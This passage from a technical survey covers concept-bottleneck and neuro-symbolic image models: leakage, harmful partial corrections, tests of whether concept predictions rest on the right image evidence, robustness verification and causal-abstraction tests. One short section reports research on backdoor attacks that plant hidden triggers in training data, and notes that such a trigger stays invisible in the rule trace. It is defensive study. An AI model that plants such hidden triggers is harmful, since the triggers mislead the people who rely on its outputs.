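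But rounding can also remove legitimate uncertainty. A value of 0.55 may mean only that the network cannot clearly detect the robot's knees. With correctly annotated concepts, two of the models also lost 15 to 16 points of accuracy when given their own rounded answers, but gained accuracy when given the true values. A drop after rounding is therefore better evidence of leakage if the true values also fail to improve accuracy.

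The results also depend on who makes the corrections. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert with a language model, each right about 80% of the time. The expert's corrections produced 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would bring, while the language model's produced only 11%. The language model did no better than chance at judging whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

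### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that developers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. If a list for classifying animals lacks "scales", a model without leakage can't reliably recognise reptiles. Few people will use an inaccurate model just because its explanations are clean.

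He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Let R be the part of the internal values that a correction leaves unchanged. The condition he calls sufficiency is

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

which means that R contains whatever the image X reveals about the label Y beyond the concepts C. The other condition, localisation, requires the information about each concept to be in the part that a correction replaces. To encourage both, he adds a term to the training loss: the label error that remains after setting every concept to its true value.

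He tested this on the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. A hybrid model had 22 concept values and 500 additional values without names. He compared it with an independently trained bottleneck, which had only the 22 concept values:

| | Hybrid model | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Correct species | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Average AUC for concepts | 0.937 | 0.939 |
| Overlap with the bottleneck's five largest weights per species | 4.3 of 5 | 4.5 of 5 (a second training run) |

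The hybrid model recognised concepts about as well and gave its largest weights to almost the same ones. Correcting its concepts also improved it. Without the extra loss term, that overlap was only 2.0, so the training method made a difference.

The experiment shows that corrections can be useful despite leakage, but it is much weaker evidence that the concepts explain the labels. For at least a quarter of the photographs, the hybrid model was right and the bottleneck was wrong, and a list of 22 concepts is unlikely to show why.

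The overlap in weights doesn't show whether the named concepts or the unnamed values contribute more to the score either, because many small weights can add up to more than a few large ones. If five concepts each have a weight of 1, the 500 unnamed values each have a weight of 0.05, and all values are 1, the concepts contribute 5 to the score and the unnamed values contribute 25.

Another of Espinosa Zarlenga's results shows that a model can respond well to corrections without offering an explanation. He chose 22 internal units of an ordinary classifier and trained the classifier with the extra loss term but no penalty for wrong concept values. Correcting these units then improved its labels, even though they were not a bottleneck, since the rest of the network could influence the label freely.

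He also objects that claims about leakage making models "uninterpretable" are often unfalsifiable, because their proponents don't define the word. This is a fair criticism of vague claims, but a more specific claim is easy to test. If the values of the 22 concepts determine the label, changing the 500 unnamed values while keeping the concepts fixed should never change the label, so a model that relies on the unnamed values fails the test.

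He replies that when the list is incomplete, a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions either. That is true of the bird, since 22 concepts may not be enough to show why it belongs to a species. But those concepts can still fully account for how the bottleneck's last step chose its label, which is what a faithful explanation of that step requires.

The robot experiments support both sides. With the incomplete list of foot shapes, the embedding model got 86% of labels right before any corrections, and the standard bottleneck got 78%. After perfect corrections of all concepts, they got 88% and 86%, so the embedding model's lead shrank from 8 percentage points to 2.

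*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts that extra information about the label can be useful if developers control it, but considers leakage between concepts always undesirable. For example, if the value of "red" also depends on whether an object is edible, someone who corrects the colour may also change the information about edibility.

### When partial corrections do harm

People rarely check every concept, and correcting only some of them can make a right decision wrong. Suppose there is a pedestrian and no red light, but the network has swapped the two concepts and reports a red light and no pedestrian. The car still stops. If a passenger changes "red light" to "no" but doesn't notice that the network missed the pedestrian, the rule gives "go". The car stops again only if the passenger also changes "pedestrian" to "yes". A partial correction can cause this error even when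 the rule is correct and there is no leakage.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, studied this problem in models with unnamed values. Espinosa Zarlenga is one of the co-authors. They define the harm from correcting a set S of concepts as

η(S) = average loss after correcting S − average loss before any correction

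They prove that the two conditions for benign leakage do not rule out harm. For any amount of harm M, there is a model that satisfies localisation exactly and sufficiency as closely as desired, yet correcting its concepts increases the average loss by more than M. This is possible because the label predictor can learn to rely on how the concept values, including their errors, occur together with the unnamed values. Correcting the concept values leaves the unnamed ones unchanged, which can produce a combination that did not occur in training. The proof does not establish how often this happens.

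To measure how correcting concepts affects a model's loss, researchers trained models on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198 without Espinosa Zarlenga's loss term but lowered it by 0.0019 with the term, as intended. However, in 91.2% of the orders, the loss still rose above its starting value at some point. Corrections did harm more often when the chosen concepts left more of the label unexplained.

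Verghese and colleagues therefore add another term, which penalizes any single correction that increases the loss:

L_mono = average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it)

With both terms, the share of orders with a harmful state fell to 51.4%, and the average of the largest increases fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Label accuracy stayed at about 78%. These increases are small, and the definition counts any increase as harmful, so the percentages overstate the problem for a typical photograph. But the figures are averages over many photographs, so they can hide cases in which a true correction turns a right label into a wrong one.

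## What evidence in the input the concept predictions rest on

Suppose the driving network outputs "pedestrian: yes" for an image of someone on a zebra crossing because it detected the stripes, and would have given the same output if the crossing had been empty. The concept value is true and the car is right to stop, but a passenger who reads "there is a pedestrian, so stop" will wrongly assume that the network detected the person.

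The concept values here are right as long as pedestrians and crossings appear together. This differs from a reasoning shortcut, in which the concept values are wrong but the mistake can't be detected from the labels.

### Why the usual checks miss it

The rule trace starts from the concept values, so it is the same whether the network detected a person or stripes. Concept accuracy does not reveal the difference either if the test images resemble the training images. Here are invented numbers for a network that outputs "pedestrian" whenever there is a crossing:

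| Content of the image | Familiar streets | New district |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on a crossing | 290 | 150 |
| Pedestrian, no crossing | 5 | 150 |
| Crossing, no pedestrian | 5 | 100 |
| Neither | 700 | 600 |
| Concept accuracy | 99% | 75% |

On familiar streets, this network is about as accurate as one that detects people. In the new district, it misses half of the pedestrians.

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, describe when such a substitute can be accurate. Suppose a network already predicts some concepts perfectly, and s of their values are clues to another concept. Each clue occurs in at least a share β of images, and when it occurs, it indicates the other concept's value correctly with probability at least 1 − α. According to their theorem, some predictor that uses only the clues has an error of at most

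α + (1 − β)^s

With five clues, α = 0.02 and β = 0.5, the bound is about 5%. The second term is the probability that no clue occurs, assuming the clues occur independently. The theorem shows that an accurate predictor can ignore the concept itself, but not that training will find one.

### Heat maps of concept predictions

One way to look for the evidence is a saliency map, a heat map of how strongly each pixel affected an output. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, made such maps for the concepts in bottleneck models trained on the bird photographs. Their main method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline image b, such as random noise, and gradually turns it into the real image x. For a concept output g, the attribution to pixel j is

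(x_j − b_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂g(b + t(x − b))/∂x_j dt

The integral averages how sensitive the output is to the pixel along the way.

For "wing pattern", the map covered the entire bird. For "leg color", none of the three methods highlighted the leg. This happened in both jointly and independently trained models, so training on the label error was not the only cause. The additional maps came from training images on which the models had predicted the concepts correctly.

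Margeloiu and colleagues published examples but no counts, and suspected that existing saliency methods might be unsuitable for concept bottlenecks. A follow-up, *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023), also found concept predictions based on the whole bird or on unrelated parts, such as the eye. Some models made predictions about a part that was not visible.

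Later work replaced examples with scores. *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) checks whether the region behind each concept prediction includes the annotated body part. Alshami and colleagues measure what share of the positive attribution falls inside the annotated region. Their results from November 2026 cover six models and three attribution methods:

| Dataset | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input × gradient |
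|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 26–40% | 53–68% | 22–29% |
| PartImageNet | 11–17% | 20–23% | 11–12% |
| Pascal-Part | 6–7% | 8–10% | 5–6% |

Most of these models had a concept accuracy of 95–99%, yet in most cases more of the attribution lay outside the right region than inside it. The amount depends on the attribution method. For the same networks on the birds, Guided Grad-CAM places about twice as much attribution inside the region as Grad-CAM does. Small parts also lower the score automatically, because a map spread evenly over the image would score only the part's share of the area. The low figures for Pascal-Part, whose parts are small, are therefore not directly comparable with those for the birds.

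### Hiding or changing parts of the image

A more direct test is to change the image and see how the predicted concept value changes. If the prediction for "tail colour" depends on the tail, hiding the tail should affect it much more than hiding the head.

Raman and colleagues blacked out the region of one concept at a time and measured the average change in the predicted probabilities. They did this on the birds and on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which the concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons.

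| Dataset | Model | Concept's own region hidden | Unrelated region hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Standard bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Birds | Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | Standard bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | Concept embedding model | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.024 | 0.008 |

For the birds, hiding one region affected the concept predictions about as much as hiding another. The result for COCO was better, perhaps because a bowl can appear with or without a spoon, whereas a bird's tail colour is usually correlated with the rest of its plumage. Raman and colleagues suggest that the newer designs could reduce the problem, but on the birds these designs reacted less to both kinds of change, so the table offers little evidence that they use the right region.

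Another experiment used artificial images with up to eight positions, each containing a triangle or a square. The shapes were independent, so one gave no clue about another, and every network predicted all concepts perfectly. The images were then changed outside a shape's region to alter the prediction for that shape as much as possible. These changes moved the predicted probability by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers.

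The search could create patterns that never occur in real images, so this result shows that a network can respond to irrelevant pixels, but not that it normally relies on them. The same kind of network was much less affected by natural variation. After training on half of the possible combinations of eight shapes, its predictions for a shape changed by at most 0.06, averaged over the concepts, when the other shapes changed. The figure was 0.14 on the birds and COCO. Training on more varied combinations reduced this sensitivity on all three datasets.

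*SUB* (2025) tests combinations that do not occur in training, using synthetic pictures of birds in which one attribute differs from what is usual for the species. People recognised the new attribute in 94.0% of cases, but the best concept model did so in only 45.7%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. On ordinary bird photographs, the models' concept accuracy had been as high as 96.7%.

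A score below chance suggests that the network recognises the species from the rest of the bird and then outputs that species' usual attributes, since it would then miss every substituted attribute. Alshami and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with six models, which recognised the new attribute in only 28–34% of cases. They also put this down to the models memorising a list of attributes for each species.

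### How labels can reward the wrong evidence

The bird dataset encourages this behaviour, because its usual version gives every photograph of a species the same concept values. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (October 2026) compares these species-level values with the annotations of individual photographs. The two agree in only about 82% of cases, and in 84% when the annotators were certain. The audit concludes that a network can only reach a concept accuracy well above 82% by predicting what is typical of the species. Annotator mistakes cause some of the disagreement, so the true limit may be higher, but the conclusion fits the results from *SUB*.

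The audit also restricted networks so that each concept score depended on one small patch of the image. A classifier trained on these scores identified 43% of species, compared with 72% for scores based on the whole image, so most of the difference must have come from evidence outside a single patch. But the restricted networks still used the wrong evidence when trained on the species-level values, predicting concepts about the bird's body, wings and tail from its head.

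Hiding the relevant part barely changed the concept scores of a concept embedding model, as Raman and colleagues had also found. The audit cites a similar result from *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025), which deleted each concept's region from the image. In models trained without human concept annotations, the scores kept 87–90% of their original value.

### Training on annotated regions

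If annotators outline each concept in the training images, developers can train the network to use those regions. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, do this with a model that divides each image into a 16 × 16 grid and gives every cell an evidence value for each concept. The average over the grid is the concept's score. Three additional loss terms train the model to:

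- match the visual features of an outlined region to the right concept,
- raise the evidence inside the region and lower it outside,
- reduce the concept's score more when the region is obscured than when a similar region elsewhere on the object is.

They then removed all three terms and trained the same network again. A "hit" means that a 90 × 90 pixel window around the strongest evidence overlaps the annotated region. The concept score is mean average precision, which measures how well the model ranks images with a concept above those without it. These are the results for four of the six datasets, with one training run each:

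| Dataset | Region terms | Correct classes | Concept score | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal-Part | Yes | 96.5% | 90.1% | 89.7% |
| Pascal-Part | No | 96.7% | 90.1% | 35.6% |
| FunnyBirds (artificial birds) | Yes | 94.6% | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| FunnyBirds (artificial birds) | No | 94.6% | 99.0% | 33.2% |
| CUB (birds) | Yes | 85.9% | 32.0% | 98.4% |
| CUB (birds) | No | 86.2% | 32.8% | 17.8% |
| CelebA (faces) | Yes | 41.2% | 73.2% | 99.9% |
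| CelebA (faces) | No | 40.9% | 73.4% | 64.8% |

The two versions have almost the same class and concept accuracy, so accuracy alone does not show which one used the right regions.

The hit rate is lenient because it counts evidence that peaks near the region. It also measures where the evidence is, which the second term trains directly. Yan and colleagues therefore tested the effect of removing regions from test images, using a different procedure from the one in training. Removing the right region lowered the concept's score by 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations, depending on the dataset, while removing a comparison region lowered it by at most 0.21. Without the third term, removing the right region lowered the score by only 0.10 to 0.84, even though the hit rates were nearly as high. Evidence in the right place therefore does not guarantee that the concept value depends on what is there.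 One reason is that a grid cell's features can contain information from elsewhere in the image.

Outlines take a lot of work to draw, but the method needs only a few. With outlines for only 5% of the training images, the hit rate was 29 to 65 percentage points higher than with none. For the driving network, developers could outline the pedestrians in a small share of the images and use empty crossings as comparison regions.

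### When the wrong reason is itself a concept

Symbolic explanations can reveal a misleading cue if the cue is one of the concepts. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2021) demonstrated this with CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-generated scenes. In the three-class version, a scene belongs to the first class if it contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is gray in all training and validation images of this class, but its colour is random in the test images.

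In one system, a network pretrained on annotated scenes turns each scene into a table of objects and their attributes, and a second network learns to predict the class from the table. Integrated gradients, applied to the table, show how much each attribute of each object contributed to a prediction. These explanations showed that the second network relied on the color gray.

The researchers then added a loss term that penalizes explanations that differ from a user's feedback. They simulated all of this feedback by supplying the true class rules or, for an ordinary image classifier, outlines of the relevant objects.

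| System | Validation images (misleading cue present) | Test images (cue removed) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 99.6% | 70.3% |
| Ordinary classifier, corrected heat maps | 99.7% | 70.8% |
| Neuro-symbolic | 98.6% | 81.7% |
| Neuro-symbolic, corrected symbolic explanations | 100.0% | 91.3% |

Correcting the heat maps barely helped because the cube's colour and shape are in the same place, so a heat map can't show which one mattered. The table lists colour and shape separately.

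One general instruction never to use "gray" raised accuracy on the first class from 53.0% to 83.5%, but average accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Since the classes are equally large, accuracy on the other two must have fallen by about 13 percentage points on average. A correction that repairs one class can evidently harm others, although the results varied considerably between runs.

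*Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) also found that a neuro-symbolic concept learner did worse on the test images than on the validation images, both on this dataset and on a modified seven-class version.

In these experiments the concept values were nearly always right, and the fault was in the learned reasoning. A pipeline with fixed, correct rules cannot make this mistake, because its rules would not include "the cube must be gray". But the same method would not reveal the network's reliance on the zebra crossing in the driving example. The table would list "pedestrian", and the symbolic explanation cannot include the crossing because "crossing" is not a concept in that example.

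### Tampered training data

Someone can also plant a misleading cue deliberately, by tampering with the training data so that a hidden cue triggers a chosen conclusion. Corallo, Conti and colleagues tested whether a reasoning stage protects against this in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026), comparing DeepProbLog with ordinary networks on four tasks, including one about driving.

DeepProbLog was more robust on average. Its reasoner often prevented the intended conclusion when that conclusion conflicted with the rules, but it gave little protection when the rules allowed the conclusion or when the aim was only to cause mistakes. It never stopped the network from learning corrupted concepts. If the manipulation succeeds, the hidden cue will not appear in the rule trace.

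### What robustness verification proves

Verification programs can prove that small changes to an image will not alter a conclusion. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, extend this from single networks to whole pipelines. For an image x and a distance ε, their method calculates limits on the probability of a conclusion y that hold for every image x′ in which no pixel value differs from x by more than ε:

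lower limit ≤ p(y | x′) ≤ upper limit

If the lower limit for "stop" is above 0.5, the car will stop for all of these images.

The method attaches the compiled rules to the network as additional layers and calculates a range for each step. Suppose small changes to the image keep "red light" between 0.85 and 0.93 and "pedestrian" between 0.1 and 0.3. The compiled driving rule is r + (1 − r) · p, where r and p are the two probabilities. Calculating each part separately gives

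- lower limit: 0.85 + 0.07 × 0.1 = 0.857
- upper limit: 0.93 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.975

The exact limits for these ranges are 0.865 and 0.951. The method's limits are wider because it uses r = 0.85 in one place and r = 0.93 in another, which cannot both be true of the same image. A positive result is therefore a valid proof, but a negative one may only mean that the limits were too wide. Accepting wider limits avoids the exact calculation, which can require checking every combination of upper and lower limits. On sums of five handwritten digits, the method verified 76.7% of cases, compared with 78.3% for exact calculation of the symbolic part.

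They also tested the method on frames from ROAD-R, a dataset of real road scenes. One network detected red lights and cars in front, and another chose whether to brake or accelerate. The rules required the car to brake for a red light or a car in front, and never to brake and accelerate at once.

| Maximum change per pixel (ε) | Images verified |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.00005 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
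| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image is 1/255, or about 0.004. The largest change in the table is a quarter of that. Manginas and colleagues expect networks trained with verification in mind to tolerate much larger changes.

The method verifies that the two networks' outputs continue to satisfy the rules, which can happen even when the outputs are false. Suppose both networks miss a red light, so "red light", "car in front" and "brake" each have a probability of 0.05 and "accelerate" has 0.95. The rules are then satisfied with a probability of about 0.91, because they allow a car to accelerate when nothing is in the way. The method could certify this image as robust even though the car is about to run a red light.

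Robustness also does not show which evidence a network used, whereas a pixel-level abductive explanation at least identifies pixels that are enough to force a concept value. A network that mistakes crossings for pedestrians could easily pass a robustness test, because tiny changes in brightness do not erase the stripes. Developers would need images of empty crossings and of pedestrians elsewhere on the road to expose the mistake, and these differ from the original by far more than ε.

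## How concepts are read from an existing network and tested for causal use

In the systems described so far, developers gave the neural network a separate output for each concept. Most networks have no such outputs. For example, a driving network trained only to choose between "stop" and "go" turns pixels into a decision through thousands of activations, the numbers that its internal units compute for each image. These activations may contain information about pedestrians and red lights, which researchers can extract in several ways and use to build a symbolic explanation. But the network did not use those symbols to reach its decision, so researchers need a separate test to find out whether the concepts in the explanation affected it.

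### Mapping networks

A mapping network is a small classifier that predicts one concept from the activations of a larger network. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite introduced the method in 2021. Leite, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, in *Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe a procedure with four steps:

1. Take a trained network, called the main network, and leave it unchanged.
2. Annotate some images with the true value of each concept and record the main network's activations on them.
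3. Train one mapping network per concept to predict its value from the activations.
4. For a new image, give the predicted concept values and the main network's output to a reasoner. The reasoner also has an ontology, a set of logical definitions that relate the concepts to one another. It looks for concept values that entail the output under these definitions.

They tested the method on XTRAINS, a set of artificial images of trains. Each of three main networks had learned to recognise one type of train. The ontology defines the second type, type B, as follows:

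type B ⇔ passenger train or long freight train

long freight train ⇔ long train and freight train

A train with at least three wagons counts as long, and one with at least two freight wagons counts as a freight train. If the main network outputs "type B" for an image and the mapping networks output "long train" and "freight train", the reasoner justifies the classification in two steps. It infers that the train is a long freight train because it is both long and a freight train, and then that it is of type B because it is a long freight train.

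An output can have more than one justification. The table shows how often the justifications were correct:

| Main network | All correct | Some correct | None correct | No justification found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 85.5% | 14.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Type B | 94.2% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Type C | 90.6% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Most of the mapping networks' inputs were unnecessary. With all of the roughly 10,500 activations from the main network's later layers, concept accuracy was between 94% and 99.5%. A search for the smallest sufficient set removed 95% of the activations on average, with little effect on accuracy. For "war train", a train with a reinforced car and a passenger car, four activations were enough, and accuracy rose from 97.2% to 99.3%. Other concepts were spread across many more activations, such as "freight wagon", which needed 2,374 in the type B network.

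The mapping networks were more accurate on concepts that matter for the train type being classified than on irrelevant ones, such as whether a train has an open-roof car, although both are visible in the images. This suggests that the main networks kept the information they needed and lost some of the rest, which is indirect evidence that they used the relevant concepts.

In 2022, Ferreira and others extended the method to tasks without an ontology. A program learns rules that predict the main network's output from the mapped concepts. For type B, it learned "freight train and long train, or passenger train and not empty train". This rule adds "not empty train" to the original definition, which makes no difference because a passenger train is never empty. The learned rules agreed with the main networks on 98.7–99.7% of images, a measure called fidelity.

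When the researchers mapped only concepts about single wagons, the program learned a different rule for type A:

(passenger car or no freight wagon) and (reinforced car or no passenger car)

This is hard to read, but it simplifies to "a passenger car and a reinforced car, or neither a passenger car nor a freight wagon". In other words, the train is either a war train or an empty train, which is the original definition. Fidelity with wagon concepts was somewhat lower, at 94.6–98.2%. Rules about whole trains and rules about wagons can both predict nearly all of the network's outputs, so high fidelity doesn't show whether the network ever computes "war train" as a separate value.

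### Logical descriptions of single neurons

Concept induction works in the opposite direction from mapping networks, which find activations that predict a given concept. It starts from a neuron and searches for a logical description of the images that activate it. Images that activate the neuron strongly serve as positive examples, and those that activate it weakly serve as negative ones. A search program combines terms from a knowledge base until it finds an expression that covers the positive examples and excludes the negative ones.

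Suppose a neuron in the driving network is strongly active for images of a pedestrian on a zebra crossing and of an empty crossing, but weakly active for images of a pedestrian on the pavement and of an empty road. "Contains a crossing" matches the neuron's activity on all four images, while "contains a pedestrian" matches it on only two. The first description would therefore correct someone who might have named the neuron "pedestrian". This works only if the knowledge base includes crossings and the examples include an empty crossing.

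Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, applied the method to networks that classify photographs of crops. Such networks can often classify a photograph from a patch that shows mostly background. In an earlier experiment they cite, a model that saw only eight background pixels per image classified 49% of plant images correctly, compared with 2.6% for guessing. The researchers wanted to know which visual properties of these patches activate the neurons.

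Their knowledge base therefore describes measured properties of a patch, such as the strength of its edges or the coarseness of its texture, instead of objects. They divided the measurements into categories and ran the search for selected neurons. They checked each resulting link between a neuron and a property on new images, using a significance test and Cliff's delta, a measure of effect size. Cliff's delta compares every patch that has the property with every patch that lacks it. It is the share of pairs in which the patch with the property activates the neuron more, minus the share in which it activates the neuron less. If those shares are 80% and 20%, Cliff's delta is 0.6.

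The study covered five datasets, four network designs, three depths and five patch positions. Of 48,013 neuron-property pairs, 13,164 (27.4%) passed. The rate was 40.2% in the middle layers and 12.0% in the deep layers. One likely reason is that deep neurons tend to react to whole objects or their parts, which measures of edges and texture describe poorly.

Networks that relied more on the background did not have a larger share of neurons with a confirmed description. The share was highest for the sugarcane dataset (40.5%), where reliance on the background was moderate, and lowest for cassava (19.2%), where reliance was high. Counting describable neurons is therefore a poor way to measure how much a network depends on the background. A confirmed description shows that a neuron is more active when, say, edges are strong, but the neuron may still have no influence on the classification.

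### Rules extracted from a network's units

Other methods turn the activations of many units into a complete set of rules. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) reviews one such method, NeSyFOLD, which works on convolutional networks. These are image classifiers whose units, called kernels, each scan the picture for a local pattern.

NeSyFOLD runs all training images through the network and records the activity of each kernel in the last convolutional layer. A threshold for each kernel, based on the mean and standard deviation of its values, converts these values to 1 or 0. A learning program then searches the resulting table for rules that predict an image's class. One such rule classifies an image as a kitchen if kernel 54 is active and kernel 3 is not.

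NeSyFOLD replaces the numbers with names by taking the images that activate a kernel most and comparing the active regions with outlines that people have drawn around objects. The score is the area of overlap divided by the total area that the two regions cover. If the active region has 100 pixels, a bed has 140 and they share 60, the score is 60/180, or about 0.33. The kernel gets the name of the object with the highest score, which makes the rules readable. For example, one rule says that an image shows a bedroom if it contains a bed and a pillow but no sink.

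A kernel's name can overstate how well the kernel matches the concept. A kernel can be named "bed" with a score of 0.33 if every other object scores lower, and the scores are compared using only the images that activate the kernel most strongly. The rule, however, applies to every image in which the kernel's activation exceeds its threshold.

Long lists of rules are also hard to follow. A training method called Elite BackProp makes each class depend on a small group of kernels, which often shortens the rules by more than 60% without reducing accuracy. Vision transformers spread information over many units, so a related method, NeSyViT, removes the transformer's final classification layer and trains a new layer whose units are nearly always close to 0 or 1. This means the rules describe a modified network.

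If developers replace the network's final layers with the extracted rules, a derivation records how the new system classifies an image. If they keep using the original network, the rules only summarise its behaviour. Sawant and Krejčí warn that such rules often approximate the boundary between a network's outputs without describing its internal computation.

### Why a readable concept may be unused

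A unit in the driving network might be active exactly when there is a pedestrian, even though every connection from it to later layers has a weight of zero. A mapping network could read "pedestrian" from this unit with perfect accuracy, and the reasoner would then explain that the car stopped because there was a pedestrian. The concept value would be true and the inference valid, but the car would have stopped whatever the unit's activation was.

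Linear probes, the simplest and most common tools for reading information from activations, have the same problem. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Sawant and Krejčí point out that detecting information this way does not explain how a network uses it to produce an output.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) studied language models' written reasoning. It compared how well a set of extracted features matched a model's activations with how much the output changed when researchers removed those features. When the match was better than the median, the effect on the output was also above the median in 54% of cases, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated.

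A network may still use a feature even if removing it has little effect, because a second pathway may carry the same information. For example, the network might detect pedestrians by both shape and movement, so that removing only one of these signals changes nothing.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, adopt three conditions for saying that part of a network represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the network must use that information for its task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. Mapping networks and probes test only the first condition.

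### Swapping activations between two images

Causal abstraction tests whether a network uses a concept by changing the concept inside the network and comparing the result with a symbolic model's prediction. The usual method is an interchange intervention, in which researchers run the network on two images, a base and a source. They copy the activations thought to encode the concept from the source run into the base run, then let the base run finish. This resembles correcting a concept value by hand, except that the new value comes from the source image.

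Suppose developers believe that a certain group of units encodes "pedestrian". They swap this group and leave everything else as it was in the base image. The driving rule then predicts the outcome from the pedestrian value of the source and the red-light value of the base:

new decision = stop if (pedestrian in source) or (red light in base), otherwise go

The table compares this prediction with two faulty networks. On ordinary images, both always decide correctly whether to stop. In the first, the chosen units contain the pedestrian value but do not affect the output. In the second, the chosen units encode only "danger", which is on for a pedestrian, a red light or both.

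| Base image | Source image | Rule's prediction | Units without influence | Units for "danger" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | Pedestrian | Stop | Go (wrong) | Stop |
| Pedestrian | Empty road | Go | Stop (wrong) | Go |
| Red light | Empty road | Stop | Stop | Go (wrong) |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Go | Stop (wrong) | Stop (wrong) |

The last row is the most revealing because each image on its own makes the car stop, but combining no pedestrian from the source with no red light from the base should make it go. A network passes only if it represents the two concepts separately and combines them according to the rule.

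Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the prediction. It depends on which images are chosen. In the table, the first network scores 25% and the second 50%. If developers instead test all 16 pairings of the four possible road situations, both networks score 75%, because many swaps leave the correct decision unchanged.

The test can also reveal a reasoning shortcut, as long as the predictions are based on what the images actually show. If a network has swapped pedestrians and red lights, copying its "pedestrian" units from an image of a pedestrian into one of an empty road will not make the car stop. But a network that detects crossings instead of people would pass if every pedestrian in the test images was on a crossing.

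Geiger and colleagues state the general condition as an equation. Let L be the network and H the symbolic model. An intervention i turns L into L_i. The map τ translates the network's activations into values of the symbolic variables, and ω translates each intervention on the network into one on the symbolic model. The symbolic model is an abstraction of the network if

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

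for every intervention i that the test allows. Changing the network and then translating its state must give the same result as translating the change and then running the symbolic model.

### Concepts spread over many units

In a trained network, a concept rarely has units of its own. Suppose p is 1 if there is a pedestrian and r is 1 if there is a red light, but the network has only these two units:

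u = (p + r)/√2

v = (r − p)/√2

Both units change with both concepts, so swapping either unit would affect both concepts. Rotating the coordinate axes separates the concept values, giving p = (u − v)/√2 and r = (u + v)/√2. Researchers can then replace p with its value from the source image and convert the result back into u and v.

In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so distributed alignment search learns one through training. It runs many swaps, compares the network's outputs with the symbolic model's predictions, and adjusts the rotation to reduce the differences. The network's weights stay fixed.

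Geiger and colleagues describe a result for a task that psychologists use to study abstract thought. The network has to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. For example, a pair of identical circles and a pair of identical squares both show sameness, so the answer is yes. A natural algorithm first checks whether the objects in each pair are the same and then compares the two results. In a network trained on this task, researchers found no separate groups of units for the intermediate results. After they rotated the network's activations, however, the algorithm matched the network's behaviour under swaps.

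### The objection that any network matches any algorithm

A rotation is a simple kind of map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be as complicated as researchers like, provided that it is reversible. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The theorem has five assumptions:

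1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as digital images and texts can.
2. No layer loses any information about the input.
3. In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into its layers in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The driving example shows why this is possible. If a layer still contains all the information about the image, a complicated map can work out from it whether there is a pedestrian and store the answer as a separate value. After a swap, the reverse map turns the changed values back into activations. Since some activations lead to "stop" and others to "go", a suitable map can always return ones that produce the predicted decision. The network then appears to follow the rule, but only because the map selected those activations.

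Experiments showed that researchers can find such maps in practice, even for networks that cannot do the task. One task was to name the recipient at the end of a sentence in which two people meet and one gives something to the other. Sutter and colleagues tested whether language models of different sizes follow an algorithm that first determines the order of the names. With a complicated map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% for untrained models with random weights. For the task with two pairs of objects, it exceeded 80% on an untrained network.

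Conclusions about where a network stores a value also depended on the map. On the task with pairs, rotations worked much worse in the third layer than in the first, which might suggest that the intermediate results are no longer available in the third layer. With complicated maps, the difference between the layers disappeared.

Researchers who allow only simple maps may miss concepts that a network encodes in a complicated way, but if they allow any map, a perfect score means nothing. According to Sutter and colleagues, there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

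### Replies to the objection

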